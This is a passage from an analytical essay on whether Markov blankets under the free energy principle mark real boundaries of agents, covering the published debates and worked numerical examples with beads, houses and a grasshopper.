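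Meeting both conditions still doesn't show that the inside infers the outside. According to Biehl and colleagues, the distribution associated with the internal state can differ from the correct one by any amount. Friston and colleagues reply that the size of this error doesn't matter if it is the same everywhere, because free energy and surprise then decrease in the same directions. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees a constant error. Even if it were constant, a bacterium could keep changing in the right direction while its estimate of the food supply stayed badly wrong, which would barely qualify as inference.

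### How special the required systems are

The added condition on circulation closes the gap in the argument, but it may exclude most of the systems the argument was about. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* examines linear systems in which all influences are weak and the influence condition holds. In these systems, the remaining dependence between inside and outside comes mainly from blanket states that act on both, and it grows with the product of the strengths of those two influences. In the example with the houses, the remaining covariance is a quarter of the square of the air's influence, so halving that influence from 1 to 0.5 reduces the covariance from 0.25 to 0.0625.

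Very weakly coupled systems therefore almost have blankets, but exact blankets require special arrangements. The terms might happen to cancel, or the influences might run one way around a ring, from external to sensory to internal to active and back to external. As the influences get stronger, even the ring generally stops producing an exact blanket, except in a system with perfectly symmetrical influences.

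Removing the circulation between the different kinds of state also requires every link between an agent and its surroundings to be equally strong in both directions. The paper argues that this symmetry is highly unusual in living things, which rely on asymmetries to regulate the flow of matter and energy across their boundaries. This objection is stronger than the missing step in the 2013 proof because it concerns how often the repaired argument applies.

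The paper also objects that the principle describes a system's average motion for a given blanket state, which can be a poor guide to what an individual does. Similarly, it argues, knowing that a population's behaviour on average maximises the number of genes passed on tells us little about how one animal will act. Friston and colleagues accept that the interpretation as inference holds only on average, and compare it to neuroscientists averaging many brain responses to the same stimulus.

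### Two models away from equilibrium

Friston had objected that linear systems are poor models of life. In *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022), Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues therefore tested two well-known nonlinear models in which the inside and outside have no direct links. They measured conditional mutual information, which is the average amount of information the inside gives about the outside once the blanket is known. It is zero when the blanket is exact and positive otherwise. For the two houses, it would be about 0.03 bits.

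One model joined two Lorenz systems, each a set of three equations known for chaotic behaviour. One variable from each system served as the blanket, which left two variables inside and two outside. Aguilera and colleagues ran 10 million trajectories from random starting points and estimated the probabilities by dividing each variable's range into 25 intervals. The mutual information between the inside and outside variables, conditional on the blanket, was positive, so the joined systems had no exact blanket.

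Two unconnected Lorenz systems gave a value near zero under the same procedure, which suggests that the dependence in the joined systems was not a sampling error. Sampling error was a concern because dividing six variables this way creates 244 million cells, many more than there were trajectories. Friston and others had earlier found a blanket in the joined systems, but only after replacing the true distribution with a Gaussian one, which can miss dependence that doesn't appear as a correlation.

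The other model was a kinetic Ising model of six units, each pointing up or down. At each time step one unit updates, and its chance of pointing up depends on the units linked to it. With so few units, Aguilera and colleagues could calculate the probabilities exactly. They did so for 10,000 random sets of link strengths at each setting, over a range of temperatures.

When all links were equally strong, the system settled into equilibrium and had an exact blanket. When the strengths varied at random, so that one unit could affect another more than the other affected it, the inside and outside remained statistically dependent even given the state of the blanket. This dependence was generally larger when the system was further from equilibrium, as measured by how easily one could tell whether a recording of it was playing forwards or backwards. It was most noticeable near the temperature at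 which the units begin to align.

These results make it unsafe to assume that an organism has an exact blanket just because a membrane surrounds it. They are weaker evidence that distance from equilibrium itself causes leakage, because lowering the temperature also strengthens the effect of every link, which alone could increase both the distance from equilibrium and the leakage. Aguilera and colleagues also caution that larger systems might behave differently, since both models have only six variables.

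### Weak blankets in large systems

*Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems* (Sakthivadivel, 2022) argues that larger systems do behave differently. A weak blanket leaves a small dependence between inside and outside, and Sakthivadivel measures its weakness with a "blanket index". For variables u and v on opposite sides of the blanket, one multiplies the circulation between u and w by the precision entry for w and v, for each variable w other than u, and adds up the products. For the two houses, the only non-zero product is 0.5 × (−1/3) = −1/6. Adding the results for all pairs gives the index for the whole system, which is zero if the blanket is exact.

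In the proof, these products are random numbers that average zero, so in a large system they mostly cancel. With n variables, the chance that a pair's total exceeds a fraction ε of its largest possible size is less than 2e^(−(n−1)ε²/2). If ε is 0.1, this bound is above 1 for 101 variables, so it guarantees nothing, but for 1,001 variables it is 1.3 per cent. Keeping every pair below the threshold takes more variables. With about 4,000, divided evenly between inside, outside and blanket, the chance that at least one pair exceeds it is below 1 per cent.

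This requires assuming that the system has a steady state and that its fast exchanges with the environment average out over the longer times on which its important features change. The circulation must also average about zero, and the products must be bounded and mostly independent of one another. Sakthivadivel accepts that these assumptions describe a particular class of complex systems, not physical systems in general. For example, the result would not cover a sugar cube dissolving in tea, because something that mixes into its environment loses its blanket.

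A more serious limitation is that the proof considers the total only as "a fraction of its largest possible size", which can fall while the total itself rises. If each product is randomly 1 or −1, 100 of them typically add up to about 10, a tenth of the maximum, while 10,000 typically add up to about 100, a hundredth of the maximum. Sakthivadivel acknowledges that the proof is about relative blanketedness, but the limitation matters a great deal for anyone who wants to know how well a boundary works.

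Suppose there are 1,000 separate towns, each with its own weather and two houses. The first house in every town is internal, the second is external, and the air in all the towns is the blanket. Only 1,000 of the million pairs of internal and external houses remain dependent, so 99.9 per cent of pairs are independent and the blanket counts as a good weak one. Adding towns has reduced the share of pairs that are dependent, but the remaining correlation in each town is still 0.2, and the total information that gets past the blanket has risen from 0.03 bits to 29.

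Heins and Da Costa suggest another reason to expect blankets in large systems. If interactions are short-range, most entries in both Q and H are zero, and the non-zero ones may never coincide. Two variables that each have five randomly chosen partners among 1,000 share none about 97.5 per cent of the time. However, the partners of real variables are not random. Two molecules on either side of the same patch of membrane are likely to interact with the same parts of it, and those are the places where a leak would matter most. For nonlinear systems, Heins and Da Costa also need the circulation between two variables not to depend on a third. They leave checking whether realistic models meet these requirements to future work.

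### What a graded blanket would measure

*On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) concludes from the high-dimensional result that "essentially all physical systems feature Markov blankets". That would answer the objection that the free energy principle applies to almost nothing, but it makes blankets much less useful for identifying agents. Friston and colleagues give the example of a mercury thermometer, in which the room's temperature is external, the mercury's temperature is sensory, its volume is active, and the height of the column is internal.

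Both definitions therefore cause problems for the proposal that a blanket measures an agent's extent. Most organisms probably don't have an exact blanket. They do have weak blankets, but so does nearly every other fairly large system.

Low leakage seems to be a poor sign of agency, although a defender could argue that better agents might have tighter blankets and use conditional mutual information to measure the leakage. A sealed vacuum flask probably leaks less than a cell does, and a perfectly isolated system would control nothing, even though it leaked nothing. Sakthivadivel likewise treats perfect isolation as an uninteresting case, because complex systems always exchange material with their surroundings.

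Memory is a bigger problem for this scale. The houses remain correlated because they retain the effects of past weather, and an animal's memory likewise keeps it correlated with its surroundings. Suppose a squirrel has buried some nuts and closed its eyes. Its brain carries information about where the nuts are, but its present sensory and active states may carry none. The brain and the nuts are then still dependent given those states, which counts as a leak. Biehl and colleagues point out more generally that, under the independence condition, internal states can't predict the outside any better than the blanket does. So a steady-state blanket can be exact only if the animal's memory adds no information about the outside beyond what its current sensory and active states carry.

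This counts against using tightness to measure a cognitive light cone, because Levin's cone includes what an agent remembers. Other things being equal, an animal that remembers more about its present surroundings has a larger cone but a leakier blanket.

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a post based on work by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, accepts that real boundaries leak, as when a virus gets into the body, but points out that people and bacteria act to reduce the leakage. This suggests a better test, which is to puncture a boundary and see whether the system repairs it. A cell can often reseal a small hole in its membrane, while a flask stays broken. The test distinguishes them by detecting repair, the feature that closure already picked out, and doesn't use the size of the blanket.

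### The grasshopper

Animals also move, which is a problem for a blanket that encloses a fixed set of space-time regions. Demski's example is a grasshopper that may jump left or right depending on what it detects. The set contains empty air if it includes both paths, and leaves out the grasshopper as soon as it jumps if it includes neither. After ten equal jumps, each left or right, the grasshopper could be in any of 11 places, so a set that covers them all includes ten places where it isn't.

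In *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, Demski credits the general argument to Sam Eisenstat. It applies to anything whose direction or speed depends on its surroundings, which includes nearly everything we would call an agent. Waiting to see which way the grasshopper jumps doesn't help, because a blanket is a property of a probability distribution over what might happen. Once we know the value of every variable, learning one of them again can't tell us anything about the others. A model could include a variable for "the grasshopper at this moment", wherever it is, but the modeller would then have to find the agent before drawing the blanket.

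A commenter replied that this argument applies only to "structural" blankets, which consist of variables already in the model. One can also define new variables from the old ones, such as the temperature of the grasshopper's skin and the light falling on it. These keep their meaning wherever the animal goes and might screen its inside from its surroundings. Demski accepted that the original argument made an unnecessary assumption, and a later note describes the post as "no longer endorsed".

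The reply shows that a moving agent can have a blanket, but it doesn't let us use the blanket to find the agent. To calculate the temperature of the skin from the properties of regions of space, we need a rule that locates the skin in every possible situation. The commenter concedes that the simplest version of the idea lacks an account of where the agent is, which is what matters for measuring spatial extent. Demski adds that derived variables may have no clear place in a causal model, in which case we lose the distinction between what enters the agent and what it does. Another commenter suggests recovering this distinction by requiring interventions on the derived variables to correspond to interventions on the underlying ones.

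A different approach lets parts change their roles over time. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) describes an algorithm that does this, in which an internal part must join the blanket before it can become external. Food could then become part of a body, and shed skin could leave it, without destroying the boundary.

### The candle flame

Candle flames, which exchange their matter much faster than animals do, came up again in a debate over *The Markov blanket trick* (2021), by Vicente Raja and colleagues. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, restates their main argument that the free energy principle can't describe some interesting systems, because it can describe only systems with a Markov blanket and these have none.

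Ramstead accepts that the argument is valid but rejects the premise that some interesting systems have no blanket, citing Sakthivadivel's result that weak blankets become typical in large systems. Because a weak blanket lets material cross it and leaves out fast changes, Ramstead suggests that things with unstable boundaries, such as flames, may have one.

This reply is open to doubt. Sakthivadivel's proof assumes that circulation averages about zero, or is at most small, but a flame depends on a steady one-way flow of fuel and hot gas. The proof also keeps each variable on the same side of the blanket, whereas the molecules in a flame soon move outside it. A model that tracks the temperatures of fixed zones could avoid the second problem, but it would still have to account for the flow.

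If Ramstead is right about the flame, the blanket no longer explains the contrast Friston drew between a flame and a cell. Ramstead also suggests reading "internal" and "external" as "tracking" and "tracked". An animal's stomach, for example, is inside its body but external to the brain states that track it. This reading makes the terms clearer, but even less tied to location in space.

### Blankets over histories

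The remaining proposal applies the blanket condition to whole histories, or paths, instead of present states. It requires the history of the inside to be independent of the history of the outside, given the history of the blanket. Sakthivadivel's *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) grants that the state-based version of the principle is inappropriate for certain simple systems, and conjectures that a path-based version would restore its explanatory power.

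The change solves the problem of the houses. Someone with a complete record of the air temperature already knows about last week's warm weather, so finding one house warm reveals nothing more about the other. Any remaining variation in each house comes from its own random disturbances, which are independent of the other's. The squirrel's memory stops counting as a leak for a similar reason. A full record of what the squirrel sensed and did would show where it buried the nuts, so examining its brain would reveal nothing more about where they are.

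The same reasoning works for any system that meets the influence condition, provided that the noise in each variable is separate and the inside and outside start out independent given the blanket. If we divide time into short steps, the probability of a whole history is a product with one factor for each variable at each step. Each factor contains only that variable and the states that directly influence it. Under the influence condition, no factor contains both an internal and an external state. Once the blanket's history is fixed, the product splits into one part that depends only on the inside and another that depends only on the outside, so the inside and outside are conditionally independent given that history.

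The division between sensory and active states is essential here. If inside and outside both acted on the same blanket variable, its history would be a common effect of the two, and they could become dependent once that history was known. Similarly, once we know that a car won't start, learning that the battery is fine makes an empty fuel tank more likely.

Blankets over histories restore the link between influence and independence without requiring equilibrium, a steady state or thousands of variables. They don't by themselves settle the case of the grasshopper, because somebody still has to say which variables belong to it at each moment. They also don't single out agents, because whether something has a blanket depends almost entirely on the influence condition, which the shells of a rock also meet.

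## Whether blankets are real boundaries or modelling tools

Hohwy and Clark disagree about where the mind's blanket lies, but both expect it to mark a boundary in the person, not just in a model of the person. Bruineberg and colleagues challenge that expectation in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, which appeared as a preprint in 2020 and in a journal in 2022, with 35 commentaries and a reply. They compare a Markov blanket to a contour line on a map, which describes the terrain accurately and usefully but isn't a physical feature of it. In their view, writers on the free energy principle started with a modelling tool of this kind and ended up treating it as a physical boundary.

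### From Pearl blankets to Friston blankets

A Pearl blanket, as Bruineberg and colleagues use the term, is an aid to reasoning. In their example, a neighbour, John, phones the owner of a house when he hears its burglar alarm, but he has tinnitus and sometimes phones when the alarm is silent. To predict whether he will phone, we only need to know whether the alarm is ringing and how bad his tinnitus is. Those two variables are the blanket of John's call, although nobody would call them a boundary around John.

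The preprint uses a network of 20 variables, 18 hidden and two observed, to show how such blankets reduce computation. A common approximate method estimates each hidden variable by averaging over the other hidden ones. For the variable x10, that would mean averaging over 17 others, but only the six variables in its blanket (two parents, two children and the children's two other parents) are needed.

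A Friston blanket, by contrast, is supposed to be part of the system under study, with a sensory side and an active side. Bruineberg and colleagues illustrate the shift from modelling tool to real boundary with a 2018 article by Micah Allen and Friston. Allen and Friston write on one page that a boundary "can be described as a Markov blanket", which is a remark about modelling. On the next page, they write that a system's existence depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket", which makes the blanket something an organism could lose.

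"The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" traces the treatment of blankets as real boundaries to Friston's 2013 simulation. Friston found a blanket in a matrix of influences between particles, then attributed it to the particles themselves. But the matrix included only electrochemical influences, and the particles also exerted mechanical forces on one another. A different threshold for counting two particles as linked would also have produced a different matrix. The blanket therefore depended on Friston's modelling choices as well as on what the particles did.

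Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that the literature treats two research programmes as one. In "inference with a model", someone uses a model to work out something hidden. For example, a neuroscientist may use brain recordings and eye movements to infer which model a person's brain is using to interpret a scene. Blankets can appear in the scientist's model or in the brain's model, but neither is a boundary between the person and their surroundings. In "inference within a model", researchers put an agent and its environment into a single model and study when one part will seem to infer the state of the other. Only this second programme could show where an agent ends, and that requires a reason to think that the parts of the model correspond to parts of the world.

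The mathematics doesn't supply that reason. If we call x10 in the 20-variable network the agent's internal state, its parents become "sensory" and its children "active". If we choose x9 instead, we get a different blanket, and nothing in the network favours either choice. The labels can also mislead, because under both choices the two variables that someone has observed count as external, while the "sensory" ones are hidden.

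### The doctor's hammer

Bruineberg and colleagues also apply the definition to the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor taps a patient's tendon with a hammer, spinal neurons fire, and the leg kicks. The same neurons respond to commands from the brain, so a simple graph has two arrows into them, one from the hammer and one from the command.

If the command is the internal state, its blanket must include its child, the activity of the spinal neurons, and that child's other parent, the doctor's hammer. The hammer is then part of the patient's sensory boundary. If the spinal neurons are internal instead, the blanket includes the movement of the leg and anything else that could move the leg, such as a kick from a bystander. One could arbitrarily exclude these other parents, but the remaining variables would no longer screen the inside from the outside.

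If the boundary lies at the closest cause, its position depends on how finely the graph describes the causal route. The hammer stretches a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal along a nerve to the spinal cord. In a graph that included these steps, the nerve signal would replace the hammer as the closest cause. Bruineberg and colleagues consider the objection that the graph without them is too crude, and answer that a more detailed graph has the same problem. They quote the philosopher Michael Anderson, who points out that there is always a cause still closer to the brain, down to the chemicals at the nearest synapse or the ions at the last gate.

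I take this to be the strongest part of the critique, and a small calculation makes it precise.

### Leaving out a bead

In the chain of four beads, the blanket of bead 1 is bead 2. Suppose a researcher has no record of bead 2 and models only the other three. The variances and covariances of those three beads stay the same, because ignoring a bead does not change how the others move. Inverting their smaller covariance matrix gives a new precision matrix.

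```
       x1     x3     x4
x1    1.5   -0.5    0
x3   -0.5    1.5   -1
x4    0     -1      2
```

The entry for beads 1 and 3 was zero and is now −0.5, even though no spring joins them. It reflects the influence that bead 2 carries between them. The entry for beads 1 and 4 is still zero, so the blanket of bead 1 is now bead 3, although the chain itself has not changed.

The blanket can also move inwards. The spring between beads 1 and 2 could be two half-springs, each twice as stiff as the whole, joined by a speck of dust that nobody had noticed. The four beads would have exactly the same covariances as before. But in a model that includes the speck, the speck is the blanket of bead 1. The four-bead model is therefore no more basic than the three-bead one, since it too could be the result of leaving something out.

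If the beads are 1 centimetre apart, the three models give the following results. The last column shows the number of nested blankets around runs that start at bead 1 and have something beyond the blanket.

| Variables in the model | Blanket of bead 1 | Its distance from bead 1 | Nested blankets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beads 1, 3 and 4 | bead 3 | 2 cm | 1 |
| Beads 1, 2, 3 and 4 | bead 2 | 1 cm | 2 |
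| The four beads and the speck | the speck | 0.5 cm | 3 |

The size of the blanket and the number of levels might each measure an agent's extent, but both change with the list of variables. For the same chain, the size varies by a factor of four and the number of levels by a factor of three. A biologist who found more nested blankets in a mouse than in a worm would have to rule out that researchers had measured more variables in mice.

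Failing to measure a variable can also make a system with a clear boundary look as if it has none. Suppose four beads are each tied to a fifth in the middle and to a wall, but not to one another. The middle bead is the blanket of each outer one. In a model without the middle bead, every outer bead is correlated with every other even when the rest are held fixed, so each one's blanket is all the rest, which leaves nothing outside it.

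Defining the correct blanket as the one in the complete model has two problems. No working biologist has a complete model of a cell. A complete description of the chain would also go down to its atoms, so the closest screen would be a layer of atoms next to whatever we had called internal, rather than the sort of boundary anyone hoped to find around a self.

### What would have to be added

Bruineberg and colleagues leave open whether blankets can correspond to real boundaries, but they claim that the correspondence needs further premises, which may turn out to be the interesting part of the argument. They consider three positions that could provide these premises.

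Literalism holds that the world is a network of interacting systems, each made of finer networks. If so, the mathematics of networks would find real boundaries, because those boundaries are features of a network. Richard Menary and Alexander Gillett, in *Are Markov Blankets Real and Does It Matter?* (2020), point out how much philosophy this assumes. They detect "Platonist and Pythagorean" attitudes in it, meaning roughly that mathematical structures exist in their own right and that the world is made of them. Bruineberg and colleagues agree that such a view could be worth defending, but they don't think it can be derived from the equations. It also wouldn't help much to measure an agent's spatial extent, because we would still have to choose among the network's many blankets.

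Realists make the weaker claim that a blanket in a good model represents a boundary in the world without being identical to it. It is hard to say which model is good. Statisticians usually prefer the simplest model that explains the data well, but the data depend on what somebody decided to record. Brain scans that average over thousands of neurons can't support a model of single neurons, however the neurons are connected. Some realists add that only the blankets of systems that minimise free energy are real boundaries. Bruineberg and colleagues answer that researchers have also described the Earth's climate, enzyme reactions and the Watt governor (a pair of spinning weights that regulates a steam engine's speed) as minimising free energy.

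Instrumentalism treats the blanket as a useful device and makes no claim about what the system contains. Bruineberg and colleagues find this position the least troublesome and the least interesting. Mel Andrews had already argued for something like it in *The Math is not the Territory* (2020). Bruineberg and colleagues cite that paper to support their charge that Friston's followers mistake features of a model for features of the world.

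According to Bruineberg and colleagues' reply, *The Emperor Is Naked*, Andrews argues in a commentary that the charge is misplaced, because using Markov blankets is a "mere modelling gambit" that does not aim to uncover the causal structure of the world. On this view, the free energy principle yields no testable claims about nature until someone adds assumptions about a particular kind of system. A blanket by itself, like a coordinate grid, could not be wrong about a cell.

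That may be how the principle ought to be read, but not everyone reads it that way. In a commentary, Friston asks whether the principle uses blankets in an ontological sense, as claims about what exists, and answers "Yes". Pezzulo and Levin also treat the blanket as more than a modelling tool, since they propose that it measures the scale of a self. If Andrews is right about the formalism, their claim needs separate evidence, because the mathematics provides none.

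### One construct or two

Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, argues that there is only one kind of blanket. The Pearl and Friston versions both use the ordinary definition, which the first applies to static problems of inference and the second to systems that change over time. Ramstead compares this to the number 1, which is the same number whether it is treated as a natural number or a real number, but has different properties in each setting. For example, there are no natural numbers between 1 and 2, but there are infinitely many real numbers.

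Bruineberg and colleagues reply that a Friston blanket is more than a statement of independence. In a process where each state depends only on the one before, the present is a Markov blanket between the past and the future, but Friston and colleagues state that this blanket is not one of the steady-state density. They also restrict the principle to systems with a particular pattern of missing influences, which excludes known counterexamples.

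Much of this disagreement is about words. A Friston blanket can satisfy the ordinary definition of a Markov blanket and also have to meet further conditions, just as a square is a rectangle that meets an extra condition. Deciding whether to count Friston blankets as a separate kind doesn't show whether organisms contain them.

The comparison with numbers may even favour the critics. In the usual constructions, the natural number 1 and the real number 1 are different objects, but mathematicians prove that the real numbers contain a copy of the natural numbers with the same arithmetic. That proof justifies ignoring the difference. Moving from a claim about a model to a claim about an organism needs a similar justification, which mathematics alone can't provide.

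Ramstead also argues that instrumentalism deserves more credit. A respectable tradition in the philosophy of physics treats all models as literally false but useful fictions. On that view, a scientist who models an organism as if it were inferring the causes of its sensations is doing only one kind of modelling, and the distinction between inference with a model and inference within one loses its importance. Ramstead adds that researchers can compare models of an organism's boundaries by how well each explains the data relative to its complexity, and so improve their picture of where the organism ends.

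Such a score can help to decide whether a hidden spring joins beads 1 and 4, because the models with and without the spring make predictions about the same four beads. But the choice that matters here is between the four-bead and three-bead models, because leaving out a bead moved the blanket. The score can't decide between those two, because they are models of different data.

If blankets are only modelling tools, Pezzulo and Levin would have to justify blanket size as a measure solely by its usefulness, for example by showing that it predicts how far ahead animals plan. An instrumentalist could then accept the measure while still regarding blankets as fictions, just as economists track prices using a basket of goods that no household actually buys.

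### Realism by degrees

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the distinction between blankets as modelling tools and blankets as real boundaries, but think Bruineberg and colleagues draw it too sharply. A researcher might start with a blanket as a tool and then refine the model by adding how a cell produces its own membrane, or how a body interacts with its surroundings. With each addition the model makes more specific claims about causes, and the researcher moves gradually from instrumentalism towards realism. These additions are parts of the explanation, not extra philosophical premises. The blanket still specifies which parts of the model concern the boundary.

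Seth and colleagues connect this with the difference between being a model and having one. An observer can describe a Watt governor as a model of the engine, since the height of its weights tracks the engine's speed, but the governor doesn't use a model to control that speed. A brain that generates predictions and uses their errors to correct them is better described as having a model. They suggest testing this stronger description by whether it leads to predictions that nobody would have made without it.

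That test is a good one, and it applies to blankets too. But the gradual route doesn't support the idea that the blanket measures the self. If a researcher adds self-production to the model and then draws the boundary around whatever produces itself, the added biology determines where the boundary lies. Seth and colleagues are right that the blanket still contributes something, but it only marks that boundary.

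In their reply, Bruineberg and colleagues welcome the idea of a spectrum but refuse to put Pearl blankets at the instrumentalist end and Friston blankets at the realist end. They say a researcher could use a Pearl blanket to find a real feature of the world, or treat a Friston blanket as a fiction. This is sensible, but their own preprint had introduced the pair as "instrumental Pearl blankets and realist Friston blankets", so commentators had some reason to place them at those ends.

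Kiverstein and Kirchhoff (2022), in *Scientific realism about Friston blankets without literalism*, accuse the critics of a "literalist fallacy", which is to suppose that anyone who thinks blankets pick out real boundaries must also think that Markov blankets literally exist in the physical world. Realists about other scientific models don't take them literally. The kinetic theory of gases treats molecules as tiny hard balls, which they aren't, but physicists still learn from it that gases consist of moving particles whose impacts cause pressure. By the same reasoning, a blanket could be an idealisation and we could still learn from it something true about how a cell keeps itself apart from its surroundings. Kiefer and Hohwy also defend a realist view in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*.

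Bruineberg and colleagues answer that some writers really have been literalists, and quote Allen and Friston again. They grant that a moderate realism is possible, but say it needs a "stable and non-arbitrary mapping" between the model and its target. So far, they say, theorists have applied the formalism only to toy systems in which they took such a mapping for granted. This answer seems right to me. Scientists came to believe in the molecules of kinetic theory partly because quite different methods of counting them gave similar numbers, whereas the table of beads shows that different methods of counting blankets give different results.

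Facchin argues that even the instrumentalist version of inference within a model fails. To find real boundaries using blankets, we would need one rule for telling which independencies correspond to boundaries and another for telling which models capture a system's structure rather than merely summarise the data. Those rules would let us learn a great deal, so Facchin thinks Bruineberg and colleagues were wrong to call the project uninteresting. But he also thinks the project is impossible, because he finds it circular to use a blanket to discover a system.

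The circularity is a real problem if the aim is to discover which systems exist, but it is less damaging if the researcher already has a starting point and wants to know what surrounds it. A hydrologist has to choose a river mouth before mapping the land that drains into it, and the resulting catchment may still surprise them. Similarly, a biologist could start with the genes in a cell's nucleus and learn something about those genes by finding out which other variables screen them from the blood. This would not show that the nucleus was the right place to start looking for a self.

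Wiese (2022), in *Does the metaphysical dog wag its formal tail?*, objects instead that it is unfair to single out the free energy principle for assuming a boundary between a system and its environment, since nearly every theory of mind does so without deriving the boundary from anything more basic. He argues that the principle adds a way to describe the same internal states twice, once as physical states and once as probabilities about the outside. This is a reasonable defence of philosophers who assume a boundary and then study what goes on inside it, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the mathematics to determine how large the self is, because they need to derive the boundary.

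### How far the critique reaches

Depending on a choice of variables doesn't make something unreal, or much of physics would be unreal too. The Earth's centre of mass is at the middle of the planet, but the centre of mass of the Earth and Moon together is about 4,700 kilometres from there. Astronomers don't regard either point as a fiction. Each is correct for the bodies it covers and helps to predict how they move.

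The same holds for at least one kind of claim about blankets. "Bead 3 screens bead 1 from bead 4" is true in all three models in the table, because leaving out other variables doesn't change the joint distribution of those three beads. But "Bead 3 is the blanket of bead 1" is true only in the model without bead 2. So the calculation shows that a thing's blanket depends on which other variables the model includes, but not that screening itself depends on the modeller.

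This narrows the critique but doesn't justify using blankets to measure an agent's extent. To measure how large a self is, Pezzulo and Levin need to identify the agent's boundary, and true statements about which variables screen off which others don't identify it. The comparison with centres of mass fails here too, because astronomers don't calculate a centre of mass to determine whether the Moon is part of the Earth.

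Temperature is a more demanding comparison, because it too summarises many variables but hardly depends on which ones we measure. If we estimate the temperature of a gas from the speeds of a million of its molecules, the typical error is less than 0.1 per cent, and a different million will give nearly the same answer. Leaving out half the molecules makes almost no difference, whereas leaving out one bead doubled the distance to the blanket.

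### Boundaries that survive redescription

Some boundaries do behave more like temperature. An example is a chain of six beads between two walls, joined by springs of strength 1 except for a spring of strength 0.1 between beads 3 and 4. Any two beads on the same side of the weak spring have a correlation of at least 0.54, while any two on opposite sides have a correlation of at most 0.23. Overlooking one bead, or one on each side, doesn't change the correlations among the rest, so a researcher will still find two groups, with weaker correlations between them than within them.

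A realist could reasonably say that the chain has a real boundary there, whatever anyone chooses to measure. A cell membrane may well be such a boundary. Conditions inside the cell resemble one another more than they resemble conditions outside, whether a biologist describes the cell by its voltage, its salts or its proteins, because many things cross the membrane only slowly or with help.

However, the feature that persists here is a difference in connection strength, not a Markov blanket. As in the shorter chain, bead 2 and bead 3 are each an exact blanket, and exact blankets keep shifting as beads come and go. A Markov blanket is defined only by whether a dependence remains, so the weak spring counts the same as any other. Stability would give us a reason to believe in some boundaries, but it would identify them by a different property. It also wouldn't identify selves, since half a chain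 of beads can have a stable boundary without being a self.

### Testing a boundary by interfering with it

Correctly predicting what happens when someone intervenes on a system could also support a claim about its boundary. In *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing*, Btesh, Bramley and Lagnado (2022) object that the flexible definition of a Friston blanket hides the difference between inference from observation and inference from intervention. Pearl's later work is largely about this difference. Bruineberg and colleagues note that researchers who use Pearl's methods to take a physical system apart treat the model as a map for deciding where to intervene, not just as the most economical summary of the data.

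The example of two houses in the same weather shows why observation isn't enough. Suppose each extra degree in the first house cools the second by exactly a third of a degree. The air still forms a perfect blanket on the statistical definition. But if someone heats the first house by 3 degrees and keeps the air as it was, the second becomes 1 degree cooler. This influence bypasses the supposed boundary, and no record of the undisturbed houses at a given moment would show it.

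In biology, one could apply the test to a model in which the receptors on a cell's surface are its only sensory states for hormones. If an experimenter blocks those receptors, changing the amount of hormone outside the cell should make no difference to the genes inside. This prediction should largely hold for insulin, which acts through surface receptors, but it fails for oestrogen, which can pass through the membrane and bind to receptors inside the cell. The modeller could then add the oestrogen dissolved in the membrane to the sensory states, which would be a real discovery about the hormone's route into the cell.

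A blanket that passes such tests is more than a convenience, because it correctly identifies which interventions will reach the inside and by what path. It is still relative to a list of variables, and passing doesn't guarantee that it surrounds an agent, since a steel safe would pass a similar test for cold air and break-ins.

Veit and Browning (2022), in *Life, mind, agency*, would fill this gap with evolutionary function. They argue that the boundaries that matter to an organism are those that contribute to its survival and reproduction, and that nobody has shown that minimising free energy amounts to the same thing. An animal that sat still in a dark room would meet few surprises but leave no offspring. Evolutionary function would at least exclude the safe and the chain of beads. It might not yield a single boundary, though, because selection has shaped cells, bodies and insect colonies,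 and biologists would draw the line in different places depending on which of these they were studying.

Btesh and colleagues argue that a creature needs some representation of where it stops and the world starts in order to work out the consequences of its own actions. They therefore suggest that the blanket is "in the eye of the beholder", with the creature as the beholder. In *Causal surgery under a Markov blanket*, Yon and Corlett (2022) develop a similar idea into a psychological hypothesis. They propose that people and some animals may build a "cognitive blanket", a model of what they can and can't control, and may refine it by trying things out. If so, they should explore more when unsure whether an outcome depends on them. There is tentative evidence that people do, although Yon and Corlett caution that random variation in behaviour can look much the same.

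A cognitive blanket would be real in a straightforward sense, because it would be a representation in somebody's brain, and experiments could show whether it was there. It also comes closer than a membrane does to what Levin means by the reach of a self. But it can be wrong, as in the patients with psychosis whom Yon and Corlett discuss. Some believe they control events that they don't, while others deny control over actions they performed. Those who believe they control more than they do have an unusually large cognitive blanket but no more influence over the world than anyone else.

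## Finding blankets in data and in built agents

Most algorithms for finding a Markov blanket start from a target variable that the user names. *Data-Driven and Cycle-Agnostic Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) compares four standard algorithms, all of this kind. One keeps every variable that still depends on the target once all the others are known. For the four beads, this amounts to reading the non-zero entries in one row of the precision matrix. The other three build up a set and then trim it. Starting from bead 1, such an algorithm might add bead 3, then add bead 2 because it carries further information, and then drop bead 3 because it contributes nothing once bead 2 is in the set.

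Building a blanket by adding variables one at a time can fail. Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end and lights up when the two switches are in different positions. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, neither gives any information about the lamp by itself, although together they determine it. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) handles such cases by considering sets of variables, but someone must still specify the target variable, which here is the lamp. To locate an agent, an algorithm would have to choose which variables are inside the blanket as well as which ones form it.

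### How dynamic detection works

In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead describe an algorithm for finding Markov blankets in data. They accept that blankets are too common to identify objects, so they choose among them by preferring the division that gives the simplest accurate description of how the whole system changes.

The data are measurements of many small elements over time, such as the position of each ball in a toy or the temperature at each point along a fuse. The algorithm assumes that three short lists of numbers underlie these measurements, one summarising the object, one its boundary and one its environment. As with any Markov blanket, the object's list and the environment's list can influence each other only through the boundary's list.

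Each element also has a label that assigns it to the object, the boundary or the environment. Its measurements depend only on the summary for that label. Labels can change over time, but an element moving between the object and the environment must be labelled as boundary in between.

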